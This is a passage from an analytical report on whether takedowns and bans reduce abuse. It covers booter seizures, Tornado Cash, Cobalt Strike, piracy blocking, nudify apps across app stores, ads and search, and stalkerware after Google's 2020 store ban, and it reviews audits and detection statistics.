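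The evidence comes from a panel of internet users whose browsing a research company tracked. A block should affect people who often visited the blocked sites more than people who rarely or never did. If the heavier users changed their habits more after a block, the block was the probable cause, assuming the groups would otherwise have followed similar trends. Unlike most studies of banned communities, this method follows people from one site to another.

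Blocking the single site in 2012 did not increase legal viewing. Its former visitors went to other piracy sites and to VPN services. After the 53 blocks in 2014, however, affected users pirated less, their use of paid legal services rose by 7 to 12 per cent, and more of them took out new subscriptions. The 19 blocks in 2013 had similar effects. *Website Blocking Revisited* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2016), an earlier paper on the 2014 round, found that visits to the blocked sites fell by about 90 per cent and that visits to other piracy sites did not rise. Total piracy among affected users fell by only 22 per cent because they already used other piracy sites.

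A simple calculation shows why the number of blocked sites could matter so much. Suppose there are 60 piracy sites and each user knows three of them, chosen at random. If a court blocks one site, nobody loses all three. If it blocks 19, about 3 per cent of users do, and if it blocks 53, about 68 per cent do. The benefit of each extra block grows as more sites are blocked. But courts block the most popular sites first, so even 19 blocks would leave far more than 3 per cent of users without a site they know.

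This can't be the whole explanation. After the 2014 blocks, many affected users still had a piracy site that worked, yet they didn't visit it more. Perhaps it lacked what they wanted, or the blocks reminded them that piracy was illegal. They could also pay a modest monthly fee and easily watch much of the same material. Making piracy slightly more annoying can be enough to deter people when the legal alternative is almost as good.

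### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Hosted? | Outlets hit at once | Repeated? | Legal substitute? | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booters, 2022–23 | Yes | 48 services, then 11 | Once, after five months | None for someone who wants to attack | Attacks fell for up to six weeks, then recovered |
| Tornado Cash, 2022 | No, it runs on a public network | One service, but its websites and links to exchanges closed together | Sanctions stayed in force until 2025 | Ordinary transfers, with less privacy | Transactions down 72% through 2023 |
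| Cobalt Strike, from 2023 | No, it runs on the user's own servers | Hundreds of addresses | Continuously | None for criminals | Copies down 80% by the maker's count, with some switching to other tools |
| Piracy sites, 2012–14 | Yes | 1, then 19, then 53 | Three rounds | Yes, paid and free streaming | No gain in legal use after one block, but less piracy and more legal use after many |

Attacks recovered within six weeks of the booter seizures, while use of Tornado Cash stayed low under sanctions, although one would expect action against hosted services like booters to work better than action against software nobody could remove. A booter's operator could buy a new address and be back the same day. Ordinary users of Tornado Cash needed a convenient website and an exchange that would accept their money, and the sanctions put pressure on both for as long as they lasted. The sanctions also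 put users at legal risk, whereas police mostly pursued the operators of booters rather than the customers, whom they believed to be largely minors.

The number of outlets targeted clearly mattered for piracy, the only case in which researchers could compare small and large rounds of takedowns in the same country. But the booter seizures show that even a large round can fail. Police took half the market offline in a day, and new sellers replaced it because demand remained and starting a booter was cheap. A piracy site takes longer to replace because it needs a large collection of films to attract many visitors.

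Evidence that repeated takedowns work better is limited. The second round of booter seizures had no measurable effect, perhaps because it was much smaller, or because the less committed operators had already left after the first. In the earlier model of copies and removals, continuous action keeps the removal rate high, while a single seizure raises it for one week. The action against Cobalt Strike was continuous, and use of the program kept falling, but it was already falling when the campaign began, so this case can't show how much the persistence added.

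Only the piracy blocks left most users with a good legal alternative, and researchers saw users switch to one only in that case. A gamer who wants to knock a rival offline has no use for a lawful service that tests the gamer's own website. Someone who wants a fake nude of a particular person likewise has no use for a lawful alternative, so the rise in legal streaming is a poor guide to how these users would respond to a ban.

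The cases may also differ less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different outcomes. If Vu and colleagues had counted only visits to the booters that returned, they would have found a lasting fall of about four-fifths, slightly larger than the fall for Tornado Cash. They found the recovery because they also counted attacks. An equivalent study of Tornado Cash would have to measure money laundering through every service, and one of Cobalt Strike would have to count break-ins with any tool.

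## Audits of nudify apps in app stores, advertising and search

Nobody appears to have counted how often people use nudify apps before and after a store removes them, as researchers did for denial-of-service attacks. Most of the evidence comes from store audits. Auditors test the apps on photos of women, usually AI-generated ones, then send the company that runs the store a list of the apps that worked and check which ones disappear.

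### Three audits of the same two stores

The Tech Transparency Project, a US group that investigates large technology companies, audited Apple's and Google's app stores three times in 2026. For its January report, *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, the group searched for obvious terms and also tested apps from a list provided by the broadcaster CNBC. It counted any app that could show a clothed woman naked, partly naked or in a bikini. It found 55 in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, including 38 that were in both, for a total of 64 different apps. After the group and CNBC contacted the companies, Google removed 31 apps and Apple removed 27, or 28 by Apple's own count.

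In April, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps* examined the top ten results a new customer would see for each of seven search terms. In tests, 18 of the 46 apps from Apple's store and 20 of the 49 from Google's could digitally undress a woman. An ad for a nudify app was the top result in three of the Apple searches. Apple's autocomplete suggestions led to nine nudify apps, and Google's led to two. Apple then removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

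The third audit is the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026). Staff set up four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, two with Apple and two with Google, and turned on parental controls for one account in each pair. They could download dozens of nudify apps with every account, 135 in total. The controls made little difference because both stores base age ratings on what developers say about their own apps. A parent who had to approve a download could see a rating that labeled the app suitable for a child.

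| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff searched | Obvious terms and a list from CNBC | Top 10 results for 7 terms | Top 15 results for 14 terms, on a 13-year-old's accounts |
| Nudify apps found | 47 Apple, 55 Google | 18 Apple, 20 Google | 135 in total |
| Removed afterwards | 27 Apple, 31 Google | 15 Apple, 7 Google | Some by each company |
| Lifetime downloads of the apps | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
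| Lifetime revenue of the apps | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |

Each audit searched differently, so the fall in the number of apps in April and the rise in October do not show a trend. The search terms allow a better comparison. All seven produced apps in April, but by October Google was blocking four of them and Apple five, so searches for those terms returned nothing. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports the same change. Searches for the usual terms easily turned up nudify apps in both stores in March but found none in June.

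The stores made the apps harder to find, at least for people who searched by name. The October audit still found 135 because it also used everyday terms for editing photos, making videos and trying on clothes. Teenagers who run one of those searches may have to install several apps before finding one that undresses people. The extra effort might discourage some, but no one has measured how many.

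### What happened to the apps after a complaint

The stores had kept four of the apps from the January audit, and these turned up again in April. Three no longer produced nudes when staff retested them but would still put a woman in a bikini. The fourth had no free features to test, and its lawyer said Google had investigated it and found it complied with the rules. The Tech Transparency Project argues that the bikini images also break Google's rule against apps that degrade or objectify people. Some developers disagree, and one called swimwear "not sexual content under any standard definition". The measured size of the problem therefore depends partly on whether auditors count bikini images.

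Changing an app can do more than removing it from a store. In October, apps that Apple and Google had removed from their stores kept working on the test phones. Many of these apps depend on a server, however, and whoever runs it can refuse requests from every phone at once. One developer in Tokyo told the auditors he hadn't known that his app, which relied on Grok, would undress people, and he responded by tightening the moderation settings. If those settings apply on the server, they restrict existing users as well as new ones.

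This approach works only if the developer cooperates. Someone who built an app to undress people has no reason to fix it, so the store can only remove the listing and close the developer's account.

### What 5.5 billion downloads means

The total of 5.5 billion downloads is equal to about two-thirds of the world's population. It includes every download of each app since its release, whatever people wanted the app for, so it doesn't measure how many abusive images were made.

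Download counts in the January audit are a poor measure of abuse. One app, which offers to show users in different outfits, had more than 10 million downloads. It could produce a nude image, but its developer said this was a fault and released a fix for Android within days. Another app had ready-made templates for undressing people and had just over 10,000 downloads. Almost all of the two apps' combined downloads therefore came from people who wanted to try on clothes.

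The jump from 483 million downloads in April to 5.5 billion in October is almost certainly due to general searches for photo and video apps, which staff added in October. These searches bring up some of the most popular software in the stores. The average app in the October audit had about 41 million downloads, compared with about 11 million in January.

To estimate abuse from download counts, we would need to know what share of users make fake nudes and how often they do it. If one download in 1,000 led to a single fake nude, 5.5 billion downloads would mean 5.5 million images, but at one in 100,000 there would be 55,000. The developers could work out the number from their servers, but outsiders can't. The revenue figure has the same problem, since most subscribers to a popular video editor may never have used it to make a fake nude.

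### Entertainment apps with the same abilities

Many apps that can make fake nudes never advertise that ability. Daffalla, Chao and Zeng (2026), in *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe*, collected 420 apps by searching both stores for face-swapping software. They could test 155. Most of the others had no face-swapping feature, allowed only the developer's own pictures as the target, or didn't work.

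The researchers gave each app four pairs of images. Each pair had a clothed person's face and a nude body, and the four pairs covered men and women with light and dark skin. All the people were AI-generated. If an app returned a vague error, the researchers tried again with clothed images only. If that worked, they concluded that the app had blocked the nudity. Otherwise, they attributed the failure to a technical fault.

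About 70 per cent of the apps had no technical safeguard against nude images. The share was 80 per cent in Apple's store and 59 per cent in Google's. None of the apps described itself as a nudify app, and most had no terms of service that specifically prohibited this use.

This is a problem for any ban based on how apps are marketed. Google's rules single out apps that "claim to undress people or see through clothing", and none of these apps makes such a claim. A store could instead test what an app does. Two researchers or reviewers can check an app by hand with a few invented photos, and the 30 per cent of apps that refused show that a filter is feasible. Daffalla and colleagues recommend making filters compulsory. Filters would keep face-swapping available for jokes and parodies, unlike a ban on the whole category.

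Of the 420 apps in their study, 43 (16 in Apple's store and 27 in Google's) disappeared from their original addresses after the researchers collected the listings but before they tried to install the apps. The stores may have removed them, or the developers may have withdrawn or moved them, so an auditor who later finds apps missing can't assume that a ban was responsible. The removals after the Tech Transparency Project's January report are easier to attribute, because Google acted within hours of telling CNBC about its review.

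### Apps that changed after approval

Audits based on search could easily miss the disguised apps in the network that WIRED investigated, because some showed their explicit version only to people who arrived through a particular ad. According to *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞* (林, 2026), AI Forensics traced 444 app records through the configuration of related websites. On 11 September 2026, 27 of the apps were still in Google's store and 21 were in Apple's.

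These numbers give a rough estimate of how long the stores took to remove the apps. The network had been publishing for around a year, so 444 apps would be about 8.5 a week. With 48 listings online at once, the average listing would have lasted between five and six weeks, which is a weekly removal probability of about 0.18 in the earlier model of copies and removals. The real figures could be quite different, because the operators published in bursts, may have withdrawn some apps themselves, and may never have got others into a store. Still, the estimate suggests that the stores were steadily removing these apps and the operators were replacing them.

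According to *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026), Apple said that "these apps complied with our rules when we reviewed them". The developers later changed the website that each app loaded its content from. Apple took down 19 apps after WIRED gave the company the associated domains. Google had removed most of the apps from its own store before WIRED asked about them.

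Apple's response suggests that tracing web infrastructure is a better way to find such apps than checking one listing at a time, which gives the operator weeks to prepare the next one. The apps' names and descriptions had nothing in common, but they shared infrastructure, so a list of domains exposed many of them at once. A store could also recheck approved apps by following their advertisements, as a customer would.

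### San Francisco's letters and Apple's new rules

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, began trying to close nudify services in August 2024, when he sued the operators of 16 websites. By February 2026 he had sued the operators of 22 (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). In July he sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about a total of 13 apps in their stores (Tate, 2026, *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*).

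The usual search terms had stopped working in June, before the letters came, so the letters can't explain that improvement. They also covered only 13 apps. Even if Apple and Google had removed all of them immediately, the October audit could still have found well over 100.

Apple announced changes to its rules on 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked it to comment on the October findings. The guidelines now expressly prohibit apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery", and Apple tightened its rule against hidden or undocumented features. It said it removes developers who add such features after review. Google said it doesn't allow apps that let users "nudify images of people", and that in this case it had suspended apps and restricted related search terms.

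Apple's announcement acknowledged that it already banned pornographic apps and hidden features. The software developer Michael Tsai therefore doubts that stronger wording will help, because reviewers "can only police deceptive behavior after the fact". The new text could still make ordinary cases easier to decide, since a reviewer can now ask whether a face-swapping app makes intimate images without consent, rather than whether it is "just plain creepy". It will help much less with an app that appears harmless during review.

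Stricter enforcement also harms honest developers. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, describes a developer of an AI photo app who lost an account for alleged manipulation. The notice didn't identify an app, a date or a screenshot. Developers who don't know what went wrong can't correct it, and losing an account means losing every app in it. As with GitHub's unexplained suspensions, outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

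### How people reach nudify websites

Removing an app from a store does not take down websites that offer the same service. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 such sites, which together had more than 40 million unique visitors a month. Research on 20 nudification websites, cited by Daffalla and colleagues, found that the undressing features were easy to find and needed no technical skill. Many sites offer a few free images and then charge as little as $1 per image.

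For the ten most popular sites, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue estimated where the visits came from:

| Route | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Typing the address or using a bookmark | 52.4% |
| Unpaid search results | 25.0% |
| Links from other websites | 16.1% |
| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display ads | 2.7% |

Blocking ads could cut use by more than 2.7 per cent. For example, if someone discovers a site through an ad, bookmarks it and returns nine times, the ad accounts for only one visit in ten, but none of the ten would have happened without it. Ads and search results probably matter most for new users, while direct visits come mainly from people who already know the site. Blocking either route would therefore have a small effect at first and a larger one as existing users lose interest and fewer newcomers replace them.

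Search engines could most clearly do more. In 2025, the institute searched Google, Yahoo and Bing for three common terms and found at least one link to a nudify tool in the first 20 results every time, according to 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*. On Bing, a tool was the top result for all three terms. The app stores later blocked similar terms. Blocking would be harder to justify on a web search engine, because victims, parents and journalists use the same words to look for help or news, but search engines could move the tools far down the results.

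The same research counted 410,592 online mentions of the tools over five years, more than 70 per cent of them on X. Many came from accounts that looked automated. Yet social media supplied less than 4 per cent of visits to the top ten sites in the later study. The two studies covered different sites and periods, but the contrast suggests that deleting thousands of spam posts might reduce traffic much less than one would expect from the number deleted. Mainstream social platforms still sent more than 5.7 million visits to sites and apps with nudify tools, led by YouTube with 1.82 million.

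### Meta's action against advertisers

Meta's rules prohibit ads for nudify services on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2025 the company sued a Hong Kong business that had run more than 87,000 such ads across at least 135 Facebook pages. Meta also promised better detection and said it had shared more than 3,800 web addresses with other technology firms, according to The Next Web.

The news outlet Indicator has searched Meta's public ad library repeatedly since then and kept finding ads for nudify apps. *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reported at least 9,156 ads from 10 September 2025 to early December, which brought Indicator's total for the year above 25,000. *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* added at least 4,431 from 4 December onwards. Some of the ads in that second count led to services that didn't deliver the promised nudes, so a count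 of ads also includes scams on would-be abusers.

Indicator's *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* found at least 11,336 ads from February to September 2026, roughly half the weekly rate of the previous autumn. AI Forensics found more than 84,000 ads since January 2026 that matched the pattern of a single network. The researchers searched the same ad library for different things, and neither total is a full count, so the lower weekly rate may not mean that Meta's enforcement was working. Measuring the effect of Meta's lawsuit would require identical searches for the months before and after it.

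The 2026 count is more useful for judging how Meta enforces its rule. The company eventually removed 85.7 per cent of the ads, but often after people had seen them. At least 5,909 of the ads, just over half, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta, so the company could have rejected them before they ran. Identical ads should be the easiest to catch, yet the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more than 600 of them aimed at British users between April and July 2025.

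Advertisers also use spare accounts. Indicator's *Meta ran 4,000 more ads for AI nudifiers* describes an operator that had run another 330 ads through other pages and accounts while Meta blocked ads for its website. The ads in that investigation reached 359,547 people in Britain and the European Union. Meta told Indicator in September that criminals were adapting their tactics to get round moderation. After the WIRED investigation, Meta said it had acted against 11,600 ad accounts and other assets linked to the network's domains, and had blocked 209 apps from advertising. Blocking an app or domain is more promising than closing an account because the operator then needs a new product to advertise as well as a new account, although this network was constantly publishing new apps.

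Even an ad that few people see may cover its cost if it brings in one paying customer before Meta deletes it. The proportion of ads removed is therefore a poor measure of success. The number of people who click before the removal would be a better one, and Meta could publish it.

### Traffic after the 2025 crackdown

Website visits come closer to measuring use. Indicator tracked ten leading nudify sites, which had more than 10 million visits in October 2025. That was 4 per cent more than six months earlier, even though MrDeepfakes had closed, Meta had sued the advertiser and the TAKE IT DOWN Act had become law in the meantime.

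Traffic to individual sites did change. One of the best-known services had 1.98 million visits in October, more than twice its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025. If it was among the ten, the other nine together must have lost around 7 per cent of their visits while it gained about a million. Enforcement may have hurt some of those nine and driven their customers to the larger site, but ordinary competition could produce the same pattern.

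The 4 per cent rise doesn't show whether enforcement slowed growth, because there is no estimate of what growth would have been without it. A sample of ten sites is also too small to show how many visitors went to new sites. The larger totals from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue don't show the trend either, because its 2025 study counted visits to 31 sites and its 2026 study counted unique visitors to 181 sites.

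Lakatos and Mantzarlis examined 85 nudify sites for *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* and called the industry "remarkably resilient." They found that some sites could accept card payments through PayPal, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and other firms, directly or through an intermediary. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue later found that many sites display familiar payment logos to reassure customers but often send the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Some sites and most nudify bots on Telegram accept Telegram's virtual currency, which customers can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores.

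A payment company that withdraws may therefore stop seeing the sales without preventing them. Its withdrawal could still deter customers who don't want to use cryptocurrency, and Apple and Google could stop sales through their own stores. But payment measures don't affect people who use only the free images, which may be all that a teenager needs to humiliate a classmate. No published figures show how many customers a service lost after a payment company cut it off.

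### Would removal from the stores reach casual users?

Removal from the stores should deter casual users most. In October, though, they could still have found a working app easily.

It is uncertain how many users depend on the stores. The researcher who led George Mason University's survey thought that many teenagers already knew other ways to reach the tools. Teenagers who have a website's address don't need the store, and those who look there for an app a friend mentioned might find it gone and get a link from the friend instead.

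Researchers could help settle this by asking teenagers where they got the first tool they used. A survey as large as George Mason's would include about 280 teenagers who had used one, enough to estimate the share who got it from an app store to within about six percentage points if the sample was representative. The survey would need to separate teenagers who only edited pictures of themselves from those who made images of other people, since a ban is meant to stop the second group. That group would be smaller, so the estimate for it would be less precise.

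## Stalkerware before and after Google's 2020 ban

An abuser, often the victim's partner, needs physical access to the victim's phone to install stalkerware. Google banned stalkerware from its app store in October 2020. As with nudify apps, researchers have counted the apps still in the store, but they have also examined the code of stalkerware apps from before and after the ban to see how developers responded. Most of this research covers Android, because its users can install banned apps from outside the store.

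### Google's rules from 2018 to 2020

Google tightened its rules in stages. *Catch Me If You Scan*, by Vijay, Saavedra and Hutchings, dates the first step to October 2018, when Google limited access to call logs and text messages to store apps that needed it for their main function. Developers had until 9 January 2019 to comply. In February 2020 Google announced a similar rule for apps that track location in the background, according to its *How we fought bad apps and developers* (2021). A ban on advertising spyware through Google took effect on 11 August 2020. Google announced the store ban on 16 September, effective 1 October. Because all these changes came within two years, we can't simply credit a later improvement to the store ban.

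The advertising ban did not stop all stalkerware ads, even at the start. Privacy International's *Stalkerware won't disappear with a notification* (2020) reports that journalists found seven known stalkerware vendors still advertising in Google's search results after the ban took effect. These companies also marketed their products to parents and employers.

Under the October rule, Google (2020) required any app that tracks a phone's user to show a permanent notification and a recognizable icon. The app could not hide what it was doing or link to a rule-breaking version outside the store. Parental and workplace monitoring remained acceptable, but those apps still had to meet the other requirements, so the exemption was narrower than Threatpost's description of it as "a significant exemption" suggests.

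The exception depends on how a developer designs and markets an app, and the developer can't control whose phone it ends up on. Privacy International argued that parental apps and stalkerware have the same technical abilities, and that many people already used parental apps to monitor partners. It also doubted the value of the notification, since whoever installs the app can often hide it. Google now asks developers of monitoring apps to declare what kind of monitoring they offer. Its built-in scanner, Play Protect, then tells the phone's user that a monitoring app is present.

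### Counting surveillance apps in the store

Google had removed hundreds of abusive apps before the ban. In *The Many Kinds of Creepware Used for Interpersonal Attacks*, Roundy, Mendelberg and colleagues studied records of the apps on more than 50 million Android devices running Norton's security software. They started with 18 known covert surveillance apps and looked for others that appeared unusually often on the same devices. They reported 1,095 apps to Google in June 2019, according to Slashdot's *Google Purged Almost 1,000 Abusive 'Creeperware' Apps. Now Some Are Coming Back* (2020). Google removed 813 of them, or 74 per cent. NYU's *Meet the “Creepware” Lurking in your Devices* confirms the number.

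Only some of those 813 apps were stalkerware, because "creepware" also covers tools for faking text messages or flooding someone's phone with calls. Of the 1,000 apps the researchers ranked highest, 372 were for surveillance. If the list they sent to Google had the same mix, and Google removed each kind at the same rate, about 300 of the 813 were surveillance apps. TechRadar's *Google removed a whole host of creepware from the Play Store* dates the removals to 2019, so the 2020 ban can't have caused them. By May 2020 some of the apps had returned with new names or added disclaimers.

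People often take a second survey as evidence that the ban worked. For *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022), Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues searched Google's store in 15 languages, using phrases that someone who wanted to track a partner might type. They collected 51,868 apps, scored the descriptions with software, and checked 350 apps by hand for each language. They confirmed 854 as dual-use and estimated that the full collection contained 3,988. Their stated method gives a lower total of about 3,430, because the software gave 8,226 apps a high score and on average 41.7 per cent of the high-scoring apps they checked were dual-use.

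An earlier team had found 2,473 dual-use apps in 2018 by searching in English from the United States. Only 411 of those, or 17 per cent, were still in the store in 2020. Almansoori and colleagues suspect that Google's 2020 policies were responsible, but the limits on call logs and messages and the removals of 2019 are more plausible causes. Their search ran from 28 April to 13 June 2020, before either the advertising ban or the store ban, and their estimate for English-language searches was already down to 1,120, even though they searched from eight countries and used a broader definition.

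Ordinary turnover probably played a part too. When Almansoori and colleagues repeated their search in February 2022, about two-thirds of the apps they found had not appeared in either earlier search. The repeated search is also the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison for the October 2020 ban.

| | Spring 2020 | February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of search | 47 days | 1 day |
| Apps collected | 51,868 | 27,584 |
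| Estimated dual-use apps | 3,988 | 2,025 |
| Dual-use share | 7.7% | 7.3% |

The estimated number of dual-use apps halved, but the number of apps collected also fell by nearly half because the second search was much shorter. The dual-use share hardly changed. It rose from 6.6 to 7.3 per cent if we use the lower 2020 estimate of 3,430 dual-use apps. These figures are therefore no evidence that the ban made such apps rarer.

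They don't show that the ban failed, either. Most of the dual-use apps were family locators, call recorders, lost-phone finders and the like, and only three of those checked by hand were openly described as usable on a partner. The rule allows many apps of this kind, so the number of covert apps could have fallen sharply without much effect on the total.

Google also tried to make the apps harder to find by blocking some searches. In 2020 the store returned no results for 23 of the 41 English phrases in the researchers' starting list that explicitly referred to tracking a partner. It blocked none of the equivalent phrases in nine of the 15 languages, and in Malay its own suggestions supplied 97 more phrases.

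### Enforcement after the ban

*Analyzing the Monetization Ecosystem of Stalkerware* (Gibson, Frost and colleagues, 2022) tested the October rule directly, using a list of stalkerware kept by the Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of security companies and victim support groups. On 2 August 2021, ten months after the ban, 145 apps on the list were still in Google's store. By 30 October the number had fallen to 129.

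The researchers ran 16 of these apps, chosen because their descriptions mentioned tracking or hiding icons. Twelve showed no notification while running in the background, and only two displayed one properly. One app did nothing except direct its user to surveillance software outside the store, which the rule explicitly forbids. Because the team chose apps that looked suspicious, 12 out of 16 is not the rate for the whole store. But a reviewer could have caught these violations by installing each app and looking at the screen.

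Automated checks have also missed covert apps. In an experiment that Vijay and colleagues cite, researchers published their own spyware app in the store, and Play Protect did not detect it for weeks.

### How developers changed their apps

Vijay and colleagues examined 82 versions of four product families, released between 2012 and 2025. They read the code of each version and ran the apps on test phones. Three of the families had an app in Google's store for at least part of the period, while the fourth was available only elsewhere.

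| Product | Presence in Google's store | Response to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-theft app | Until 2019, then again from October 2023 | Moved to its own website to keep access to calls and messages, then returned with a limited version and kept selling the full one outside |
| Remote camera and location app | Full version until late 2021 | Split in two, with a viewer in the store and the surveillance part on a website |
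| Parental monitoring app with a more powerful sister product | Parental app only | Gave up call logs and messages 11 months after the deadline, while the sister product kept them |
| App openly sold for spying on partners | Never | Ignored the rules, and later took a new name as a parental app |

The store did change what its customers could get. Versions of the apps distributed outside the store asked for more permissions and had message-monitoring features that the store versions lacked. Sometimes developers kept a feature but changed how it worked. For example, the anti-theft app's website version could secretly take a photo remotely, while the store version took one only after someone failed to unlock the phone. Only the website version could read what other apps displayed.

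Vijay and colleagues conclude that Google's policies "displace rather than eliminate" abusive functions. The same companies still offered the functions that had disappeared from Google's app store, and one store app linked to its unrestricted counterpart. Developers who had never relied on the store had no reason to change. They kept building their apps for old versions of Android, which let them avoid some newer privacy protections.

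The study provides strong evidence that the abusive functions moved outside the store, but it doesn't measure how many users followed them. Suppose an app has 10,000 users in the store, and after its removal only 1,000 people install the full version from a website. Use would have fallen by 90% even though every abusive function survived. To calculate the share of users who moved, we would need installation figures from both the store and the website, which vendors don't publish.

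The choice of products also makes the ban look less effective. Vijay and colleagues selected families that had been active recently and had many old versions to study, which would have excluded any developer who gave up when the store removed an app. The four histories show how surviving vendors adapt, but they can't be used to estimate how many survived.

One of the study's criticisms of Google may be too harsh. The parental app added the monitoring declaration in June 2023, which Vijay and colleagues call nearly three years late. But the requirements that Gibson and colleagues quote from the 2020 policy don't include a declaration. If Google added that requirement later, the delay was shorter.

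Unofficial copies mattered less for stalkerware than they do for open-source software. Vijay and colleagues found seven modified versions in third-party app markets. Four appeared to work exactly like official releases. The other three contained no working surveillance; one showed advertisements, and two only told the user to visit a website.

### Android's own defences

Store rules cover only apps distributed through the store, but changes to Android itself can also affect sideloaded apps. *Thwart Me If You Can* (Jadhav, Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) studied 8,428 samples that the Coalition Against Stalkerware had collected up to December 2022. About 91 per cent could track location, 70 per cent could read text messages and 54 per cent could read call logs.

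The researchers compared apps built for successive versions of Android. If a new version had blocked some form of surveillance, apps built for it should have lost the corresponding function. None of the functions disappeared. For example, Android 11 narrowed access to information about phone numbers, but 136 of the 335 samples built for Android 11 or later still logged calls.

That is 41 per cent, compared with 54 per cent of the whole collection, so the change may have had some effect, or the newer apps may just have concentrated on other features. Jadhav and colleagues worked mostly from code, which can include functions that no longer work on new phones. They ran many of the apps to check their findings, but they acknowledge that they can't be certain about every sample. The study is therefore stronger evidence against a collapse in what stalkerware can do than against a modest decline.

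Android's defences against stalkerware are weak mainly because they rely on whoever is holding the phone to protect it. The abuser answers the prompt that asks whether an app may track location. Many of the apps guided the person installing them through the warnings and permission screens. About 765 samples requested no permissions, and the ones the researchers ran were instructions for installing something else. Such an app looks harmless to a scanner because it does no surveillance itself.

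Google also lets older apps keep working on new phones, so developers can avoid some restrictions by not updating their apps. Stalkerware abuses some functions that help disabled people use their phones, so Google can't remove those functions without harming these users.

Some changes did help. Jadhav and colleagues credit Android 8 with making real-time tracking harder by limiting how often background apps could receive a new location. Android 12 added an icon that appears whenever an app uses the camera or microphone. The researchers expect a significant effect from the tighter controls on sideloaded apps in Android 14 and later, which Google introduced after the study ended.

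Jadhav and colleagues also suggest a delay before an app gets permanent access to sensitive data, so that an abuser who has the phone for five minutes couldn't finish setting up the app in one visit. Vijay and colleagues would add recurring alerts that nobody can dismiss. But alerts are risky because a victim who removes the app may provoke the abuser. Some victims know they are being watched and can't safely do anything about it.

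### Payments and advertising

A ban could still make it harder for vendors to earn money. To look for this effect, Gibson and colleagues searched the code of stalkerware apps for Google's billing system, which works only for apps in its store. They roughly estimated each app's age from the date it first reached VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware.

| Apps | Number | Contained Google's billing code |
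|---|---|---|
| First seen in the year before the ban | 112 | 57% |
| First seen before the ban and still in the store in 2021 | 59 | 83% |
| First seen in the year after the ban, outside the store | 300 | 15% |

The fall from 57 to 15 per cent is partly due to which apps were compared. The last group contains only apps from outside the store, where Google's billing doesn't work, so most of them would have lacked the billing code with or without a ban. The 15 per cent that did contain it may have been intended for the store originally.

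Gibson and colleagues conclude that vendors switched to other payment companies, but their counts only weakly support this. In equal samples, references to PayPal, Square and Visa were less common in both later groups of apps than in the group from before the ban, while references to Mastercard and subscriptions became more common. The counts don't show how much the vendors earned, because the researchers could see payment code but not payments.

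Of the 6,432 apps in the study with readable code, 1,738 contained software for showing ads, and 1,720 of those used Google's AdMob. AdMob was the only advertising network in 1,468 apps. Google's terms already forbid stalkerware from using AdMob, so Google could cut off much of this ad income by enforcing that rule, including for apps outside its store.

Income from other sources would be harder to stop. Gibson and colleagues compare stalkerware with pharmaceutical spam, where a handful of banks processed most of the payments and cutting them off stopped the campaigns. Stalkerware vendors have more ways to charge customers. Nine of the 16 apps that the researchers tested were free and showed no ads, so financial pressure might not affect them.

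### Why the detection counts conflict

Antivirus companies can see stalkerware wherever it came from, so their figures should come closer to measuring use. The two best-known sets of figures point in opposite directions. Kaspersky's annual reports give the number of its mobile users whose phones had stalkerware:

| Year | Affected Kaspersky users |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 67,500 |
| 2020 | 53,870 |
| 2021 | 32,694 |
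| 2022 | 29,312 |
| 2023 | 31,031 |

Avast, by contrast, reported that encounters with mobile stalkerware rose by 239 per cent worldwide from 2020 to 2023, according to Vijay and colleagues.

Both could be accurate, because a company's count depends on three things:

detections = customers × share of phones with stalkerware × share of that stalkerware the software recognizes

Suppose a security company has 10 million customers, and 0.5 per cent of them, or 50,000, have stalkerware on their phones. If its software detects 20 per cent of these cases, the company reports 10,000. If the software improves and detects 68 per cent, the company reports 34,000, a rise of 240 per cent, although no more people are being spied on. If another company loses half its customers and its software stays the same, it will report a fall of 50 per cent.

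Antivirus engines varied widely in whether they detected stalkerware. Jadhav and colleagues found that, on average, only 29 per cent of the engines on VirusTotal flagged a given stalkerware sample. Companies were also learning about many more apps. Members of the Coalition Against Stalkerware added 8,195 samples to their shared list between July 2020 and November 2021. A company that began using the list would have found more stalkerware even if the amount in circulation was falling.

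Companies also define stalkerware differently. In tests by Vijay and colleagues, an average of 32 of 66 antivirus engines flagged the app openly sold for spying on partners. Only two flagged the parental app, and none flagged the current store version of the anti-theft app. A company that counts parental apps will therefore report far more cases than one that doesn't. Roundy and colleagues found that 107 apps with several surveillance functions affected 172,000 Norton customers in 2017, about two and a half times Kaspersky's figure for 2019.

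Kaspersky's stalkerware count fell by 39 per cent in 2021, the first full year after the store ban. This was its largest annual fall, as we would expect if the ban worked, but the count had already fallen by 20 per cent in 2020, when the ban was in force for only three months. The raw totals also aren't adjusted for changes in the number or location of Kaspersky's customers, and the US government's 2024 ban on sales of Kaspersky software makes later comparisons even harder.

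A fairer measure would be the number of cases per million customers, using the same list of apps every year. Norton's records would be well suited to this because they show which apps were on each phone, including those the antivirus software did not recognize at the time. Researchers could use them to count the same apps before and after October 2020.

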